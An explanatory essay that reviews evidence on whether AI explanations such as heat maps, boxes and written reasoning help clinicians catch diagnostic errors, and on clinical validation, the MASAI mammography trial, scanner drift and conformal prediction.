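Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. The next six patients came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that another was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and that its explanation highlighted body fat.

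The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped moderately or not at all. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

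This is discouraging because the maps highlighted something irrelevant, as their defenders hope they will. But a clinician who sees color over the soft tissue of the chest still has to work out that the model is responding to body weight, and then decide how far to discount the diagnosis. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Radiologists might have found this easier than the general hospital staff who took part.

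### Marked regions and comparison films

A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two other kinds of explanation in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. The participants were 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents. Each assessed eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional tool called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six X-rays and incorrect for two.

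Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's film. Radiologists on the team made both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment shows how physicians respond to explanations, but not whether a real model's explanations would be faithful.

| | Boxes | Comparison films |
|---|---|---|
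| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time considering right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time considering wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians were more accurate with boxes than with comparison films when the advice was right, but there was no detectable difference when it was wrong. On a measure that combined agreement and speed, physicians with boxes showed more "simple trust", the team's term for reliance without verification, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect on their own decisions.

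Part of the benefit probably came from showing physicians where to look. Boxes had their largest advantage on a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison film. A box can help someone find a fracture without revealing anything about how a model works. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that either kind of explanation is better than a diagnosis alone.

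### Trust and accuracy in diagnosing melanoma

Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built a system that names the signs of melanoma it detects in a photograph of the skin and outlines them on the image. They tested it with 116 clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). The clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

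| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Their accuracy rose by less than one point, which was not significant. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.9. The explanations may have made clinicians more likely to accept the system's mistakes, but this increase could also be due to chance.

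In the third phase, the clinicians could also see how confident the system was. Their trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, so their trust was of little use for spotting errors.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% when the AI gave only a diagnosis to 82.7% when it also gave an explanation. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

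The team suggested several reasons for the better result. The classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the system displayed only its most confident explanation instead of every sign it had detected. But all the dermatologists saw the same images first without explanations and then with them. The team argued that doctors rarely remember medical images, but the study had no group that diagnosed the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain could still come from practice.

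Eye tracking showed that the explanations did not save the dermatologists any visual effort. When they agreed with the system, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, they averaged 19.6 and 22.7. They looked more when they disagreed, which suggests that they didn't overrule the system carelessly. That extra scrutiny doesn't help when a clinician agrees with a wrong answer and has no reason to look again.

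### Written reasoning and drafted reports

Written rationales have had some of the best results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases of varying difficulty, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, each in a different format. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong.

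| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that reading the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion very well, because when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the plain format (30.6%).

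The persuasive explanation in the worked example suggests that the radiologists may also have gained accuracy because explanations led them to follow GPT-4 more often. GPT-4 was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so following it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. It also gave more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, so the group that saw this reasoning received better advice. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, reasoning had no significant effect.

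Some evidence does support the view that reasoning exposes mistakes. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. Spitzer and colleagues also pointed out that the matched cases excluded those where the advice made the most difference. But the experiment is much better evidence that the format of advice matters than that reasoning exposes mistakes. Radiologists did particularly badly with the ranked list, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set and discourage them from thinking of a sixth.

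Research on drafted reports has focused mainly on speed and opinions. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists wrote reports with either a model's full reasoning or only a list of its predicted findings. The full reasoning saved substantial time, but the list saved little because radiologists still had to find and describe each abnormality themselves. One reader had overlooked a displaced windpipe until seeing it in the model's output.

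The radiologists also rated whether the AI had biased them towards incorrect conclusions. They can't judge this well, because someone who accepts a false finding usually doesn't know it is false. A better test would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports.

### Why the results differ

The participants' expertise accounts for some of the disagreement between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms on brain scans. On scans with false alarms from the AI, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and wrong advice did affect very experienced radiologists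 in the mammography experiment.

Expertise may also affect how much a clinician gains from an explanation. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience using a dermatoscope benefited slightly more. A clinician who has seen many polymorphous vessels can more easily check an explanation that names one. The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured years of work as a dermatologist rather than how often clinicians used a dermatoscope.

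Some outputs are also harder to check than others. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which automation bias increased when advice was harder to verify. A box around a rib fracture makes checking easier, whereas a heat map over body fat gives the clinician something else to interpret. An explanation also has less to add if the diagnosis alone already helps a great deal. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain MRI rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

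Many experiments contain too little wrong advice to test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Suppose an explanation reduces the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 385 readings with wrong advice in each group, and more if each clinician contributes several. The Johns Hopkins experiment had 191 such readings with boxes and 238 with comparison films. It found no difference between the two groups on wrong advice, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation expose errors equally well.

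Adding more errors makes an experiment less like a clinic. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, and the software missed 14 of those cancers. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a reader may go for weeks without seeing a cancer that the software missed. That might make readers less watchful than in the experiment, though being responsible for real patients might make them more careful.

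How often radiologists follow wrong advice also varies between experiments. In a study from Milan, they followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The quality of the research varies too. The systematic review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and the participants in one of those eight were not experts.

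### Training and better design

The results may be disappointing because researchers have mostly tested poor explanations on people who had never learned to use them. The best evidence for this view comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, with help from either a black-box or an explainable system. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the black-box system and 83.8% with the explainable one, a significant difference of 4.7 points.

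Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more disease. The improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. Judging from the reported figures, specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, which would spare some patients an unnecessary follow-up scan.

The melanoma studies also suggest that design matters, since the change from no significant gain to a small one came with a simpler display and a better classifier. For a complicated diagnosis, the right design may depend on the kind of error clinicians need to catch. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed radiologists about explanations for cancer staging, the assessment of how far a tumor has spread. Explanations that marked individual lesions helped them find mistakes about those lesions, but not mistakes in how the system combined them into a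 stage.

Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The evidence on showing probabilities is mixed. Low scores may have helped mammography readers dismiss false alarms, but in the 2024 melanoma study, displaying the system's confidence didn't affect clinicians' trust. There is even less direct evidence that training helps clinicians use explanations to catch errors.

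A different approach is to make clinicians think before they see the advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) cites 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reporting that this kind of "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane recommends that trainees form their own reading before they open the AI output, and that they treat a heat map as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance.

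Radiologists who read an image before seeing the software's suggestion may benefit less from it. Spitzer and colleagues mention research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A radiologist who has already decided that a film is normal may be harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Whether reading first is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right when the radiologist is wrong.

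## Whether clinical validation can take the place of explanation

Explanations have so far done little to help clinicians catch a classifier's mistakes. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should instead rely on clinical validation, which tests how well the software works, first on stored images and ideally then in a trial with patients. Others think testing can't replace understanding the model, or that developers should build models that need no separate explanation.

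### London's argument from medicine

The ethicist Alex John London made a well-known case for testing in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, summarize it before disputing it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine often works without knowing causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood.
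2. Where that knowledge is missing, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should.
3. A less accurate diagnostic model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.
4. A general preference for simpler models therefore harms patients, unless somebody can show a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. London called such a preference a "lethal prejudice".

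The history of breast cancer surgery supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) prefers readable models, but describes the reasoning behind London's position as an argument from consistency, that AI should meet the same evidential standards as other medical interventions.

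Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They argue that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because controlling the ways it can fail requires some knowledge of how it works. They also consider ignorance of how a drug works a gap that researchers should try to close, not a standard for new technology. They add that a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues argue more narrowly that the aspirin argument succeeds as an argument against a ban on black boxes but doesn't show that a readable model has no advantages.

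The two sides disagree about a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Its developers preferred a less accurate but readable model because they could correct how it handled asthma. London replied that the network had correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the danger would come from using it for a different purpose, such as deciding who needs intensive care. He would restrict each model to the exact task on which it has passed a test. His answer is good if somebody foresees the wrong use, but a readable model gives a doctor some chance of spotting the problem when nobody has.

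### Explanations for one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. A doctor still has to decide whether an explanation makes sense for the patient, often by intuition alone. They recommended rigorous validation, both on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations. They did not dismiss explanations entirely. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said explanations should help people audit and monitor systems.

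Cinà and colleagues reply that whether this objection holds depends on the kind of data. If software shows that a patient's glucose level raised a risk score, a doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether the reason is sensible. This is their best reply, but it helps least in radiology. They concede that images are harder, because a highlighted region doesn't show what the network recognized there.

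Like explanation methods, clinical validation can't show whether a model's diagnosis is correct in a single case. But validation can at least measure the model's error rate, whereas a doctor usually can't find out whether a heat map accurately reflects how the model reached its diagnosis.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that explanations can give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. A post-hoc method typically fits a simpler model to the black box's outputs. This model is an imperfect copy, since a perfect one could replace the black box, so the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Many doctors already prescribe drugs without having studied the trials, because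 they trust the regulator and the experts who have.

They make an exception for rationing. If software helps decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires that the rules be clear in advance.

Cinà and colleagues compare misleading explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse without anyone proposing to abandon significance testing. They recommend training users better. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a p-value has an exact definition that a trained reader can apply, while a heat map can mislead even someone who reads it correctly. Their stronger argument is that explanations can improve trials. A developer who discovers that a model relies on a hospital's marker can discard the model before testing it on patients. Babic and colleagues also accept explanations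 as a source of hypotheses for researchers, so the disagreement is about whether doctors should see them and whether the law should require them.

### Readable models and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. But according to Hatherley and colleagues, she argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth. Developers who understand a model's results can process the data better next time, and the gain may outweigh any small difference in performance between algorithms. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no readable model is as accurate. London instead places the burden of proof on those who favor the simpler model.

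The best reply to Rudin is that her case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Babic and colleagues argue that image recognition involves so many variables that requiring simple models may reduce accuracy. Rudin can point to image models that lost little or no accuracy, such as the concept bottleneck model for knee arthritis, but the same design did worse on birds. Concept scores can also carry hidden information, so a model that looks readable still needs testing.

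Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that a readable model may serve patients better even if it is less accurate. Software that only advises doctors can't help a patient until a doctor acts on its output. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 cancers. A black box flags 90 of them, but the doctors distrust it and act on only 60% of the flags, so 54 patients benefit. A readable model flags only 80, but the doctors act on 80% of them, so 64 patients benefit. They cite research on "algorithmic aversion", in which experts reject a system that performs well, particularly after seeing it make a mistake or when they find it opaque.

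Those numbers are invented, and the result depends on the two acceptance rates. Greater trust could also make doctors accept more false alarms, and in several of the reader experiments, explanations increased agreement with wrong advice. The argument therefore supports better trials, because a trial with doctors measures what happens to patients after the doctors have accepted or rejected the advice. London also wanted such trials. A trial that compared a readable model with a black box on a given task could show which side was right for that task.

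### The MASAI trial

The case for relying on clinical validation has strong evidence from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial within Sweden's breast screening program. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

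Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening groups and included all but 19 in the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, commercial software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

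The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. The table adds the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

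| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with the AI-supported method. The ratio of its rate to the old method's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method met the criterion for non-inferiority.

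AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" overstates this result. The difference was about 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it. It could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval includes 1 and the p-value was 0.41. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the study was too small to show superiority.

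The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The expert panel thinks the gain is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

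These results support London's position well. The trial tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, so the figures include any automation bias. Nobody had to know why the software gave a mammogram a score of 10. Hatherley and colleagues feared that doctors might fail to benefit from an opaque system's accuracy, and the results suggest that this doesn't always happen. The results don't count against Rudin, because the trial didn't compare the software with a readable model.

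### One woman, one result

A trial like MASAI establishes an average benefit in a particular setting. As Hall reports, the researchers acknowledged that they had used one make of mammography equipment, one AI product and one round of screening, and had no data on race or ethnicity. Some women in the AI group may have had a cancer that a second radiologist would have caught, but the trial data can't show which women, because each was screened in only one of the two ways.

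Clinicians can also learn little about a single score from the average. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. It gave the top score of 10 to 11,963 of them. Screening had found cancer in 642 of these, and another 90 preceded an interval cancer, so about 6% of the top scores belonged to women with a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who sees a 10 has reason to look more closely at the mammogram, but still has to work out whether the woman has cancer.

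### New versions, scanners and patients

Larsen and colleagues also ran a newer version, 2.1, on the same examinations. It performed better overall, raising the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5% and the AUC for all cancers from 0.908 to 0.928. But 11 screen-detected cancers that had scored 10 with the old version scored lower with the new one. In three of those cases, both radiologists had independently rated the mammogram as at least moderately suspicious. Under MASAI's rule, all 11 would have been read by one radiologist instead of two. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it.

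This comparison used stored images, so it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. Version 2.1 went on the market in December 2024, more than a year before the final MASAI results for version 1.7 came out. Cinà and colleagues list such delays, along with cost and unrepresentative patients, among the limits of clinical trials.

A change of scanner can matter much more. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a different commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program. They simulated the software making decisions alone, first with one threshold for all three scanners and then with a separate threshold for each.

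| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, same threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, same threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. A separate threshold improved the Philips results but did not bring them up to the level of the others. The numbers of cancers are small, and the team chose the thresholds on the same images it used to test them, so the results at a new hospital could be worse.

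Patients and equipment can also change together over time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the system's threshold using older data. In the first weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the threshold no longer suited the images. After they reset it, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

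Two weeks of recall rates were enough to reveal this problem without an explanation, which favors monitoring over explanation for detecting change. Finding the cause is harder. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found differences in image processing, dose and software versions among 498 UK machines, but did not measure their effect on AI.

### Uncertainty and abstention

Software can help a clinician with a single case, even without giving reasons, by reporting how uncertain its answer is. If a model is well calibrated, a radiologist can treat a score of 0.62 as close to even odds and a score of 0.97 as a strong suspicion. But the probability describes the group of films with that score, and the patient may differ from others in the group in ways the model does not account for.

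Another approach is to train several networks and compare their scores for the same film. If they disagree widely, the radiologist has a reason to be careful. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the score is right, because networks trained on the same films may all have learned to rely on the same hospital marker.

A developer can also let the software abstain, or decline to answer, when it is too uncertain. Suppose a classifier gets 64 of 1,000 films wrong. If it abstains on the 200 least certain films, which include 40 of those errors, its error rate falls from 6.4% to 3% (24 errors in 800 films), and radiologists read the 200 difficult films without a suggestion. As with the skin app that rejected blurry photographs, the hospital needs to know both the error rate and the share of films the software declines. Abstention doesn't catch the remaining 24 errors because the software was confident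 enough to answer on those films.

### A conformal prediction example

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right label at least as often as the hospital has specified, for example 90% of the time. If the set contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the software has in effect given no diagnosis.

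The hospital first collects films that the model did not see in training and that have trustworthy diagnoses. This example uses 19, although a real hospital would want hundreds. For each film, it calculates how badly the model did:

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct label)

If a film shows pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.8, then s = 0.2. The hospital sorts the 19 values from smallest to largest and picks one as a cutoff. With n films and a tolerated error rate α, the position of the cutoff is:

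k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 18th value is 0.65. For a new patient, the software computes s for each possible label and keeps the labels for which s is 0.65 or less.

A film that scores 0.62 for pneumonia gives s = 0.38 for "pneumonia" and s = 0.62 for "no pneumonia". Both are below the cutoff, so the software returns both labels and leaves the decision to the radiologist. A film that scores 0.90 gives 0.10 and 0.90, so the software returns only "pneumonia".

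The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new film comes from the same population as the 19 others, its s is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and in that case the software keeps the correct label. The argument works however poor the model is, and nobody has to know how the model reaches its scores. (A poor model simply returns both labels more often.)

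The guarantee holds only on average over cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are healthy and 100 have pneumonia. If the set contains the right label for 870 of the healthy patients and 30 of the sick ones, the software meets a 90% guarantee even though the set omits the right label for 70 of the 100 patients with pneumonia. A hospital can prevent this by calculating separate cutoffs for films with and without pneumonia, but it can't do so for a group that nobody has identified, such as patients with an untreated collapsed lung in a dataset that doesn't record chest drains.

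The 90% also doesn't apply to just the cases in which the software gives a single label. If 400 of 1,000 films get both labels, those 400 answers can't be wrong. The 100 errors that the 90% figure allows could then all fall among the other 600 films, so a single label could be wrong about 17% of the time.

The guarantee also fails when the patients or the images change, because new films then no longer come from the same population as those used to set the cutoff. Suppose a film of a patient with pneumonia would have scored 0.50 on the old scanner, and the software would have returned both labels. If a new scanner lowers the score to 0.30, s for "pneumonia" becomes 0.70, which is above the cutoff, and the software returns only "no pneumonia". The radiologist would see a single wrong label with the same 90% guarantee. Recalculating the cutoff on recent local films with reliable diagnoses would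 restore the guarantee, but the hospital first has to notice the change.
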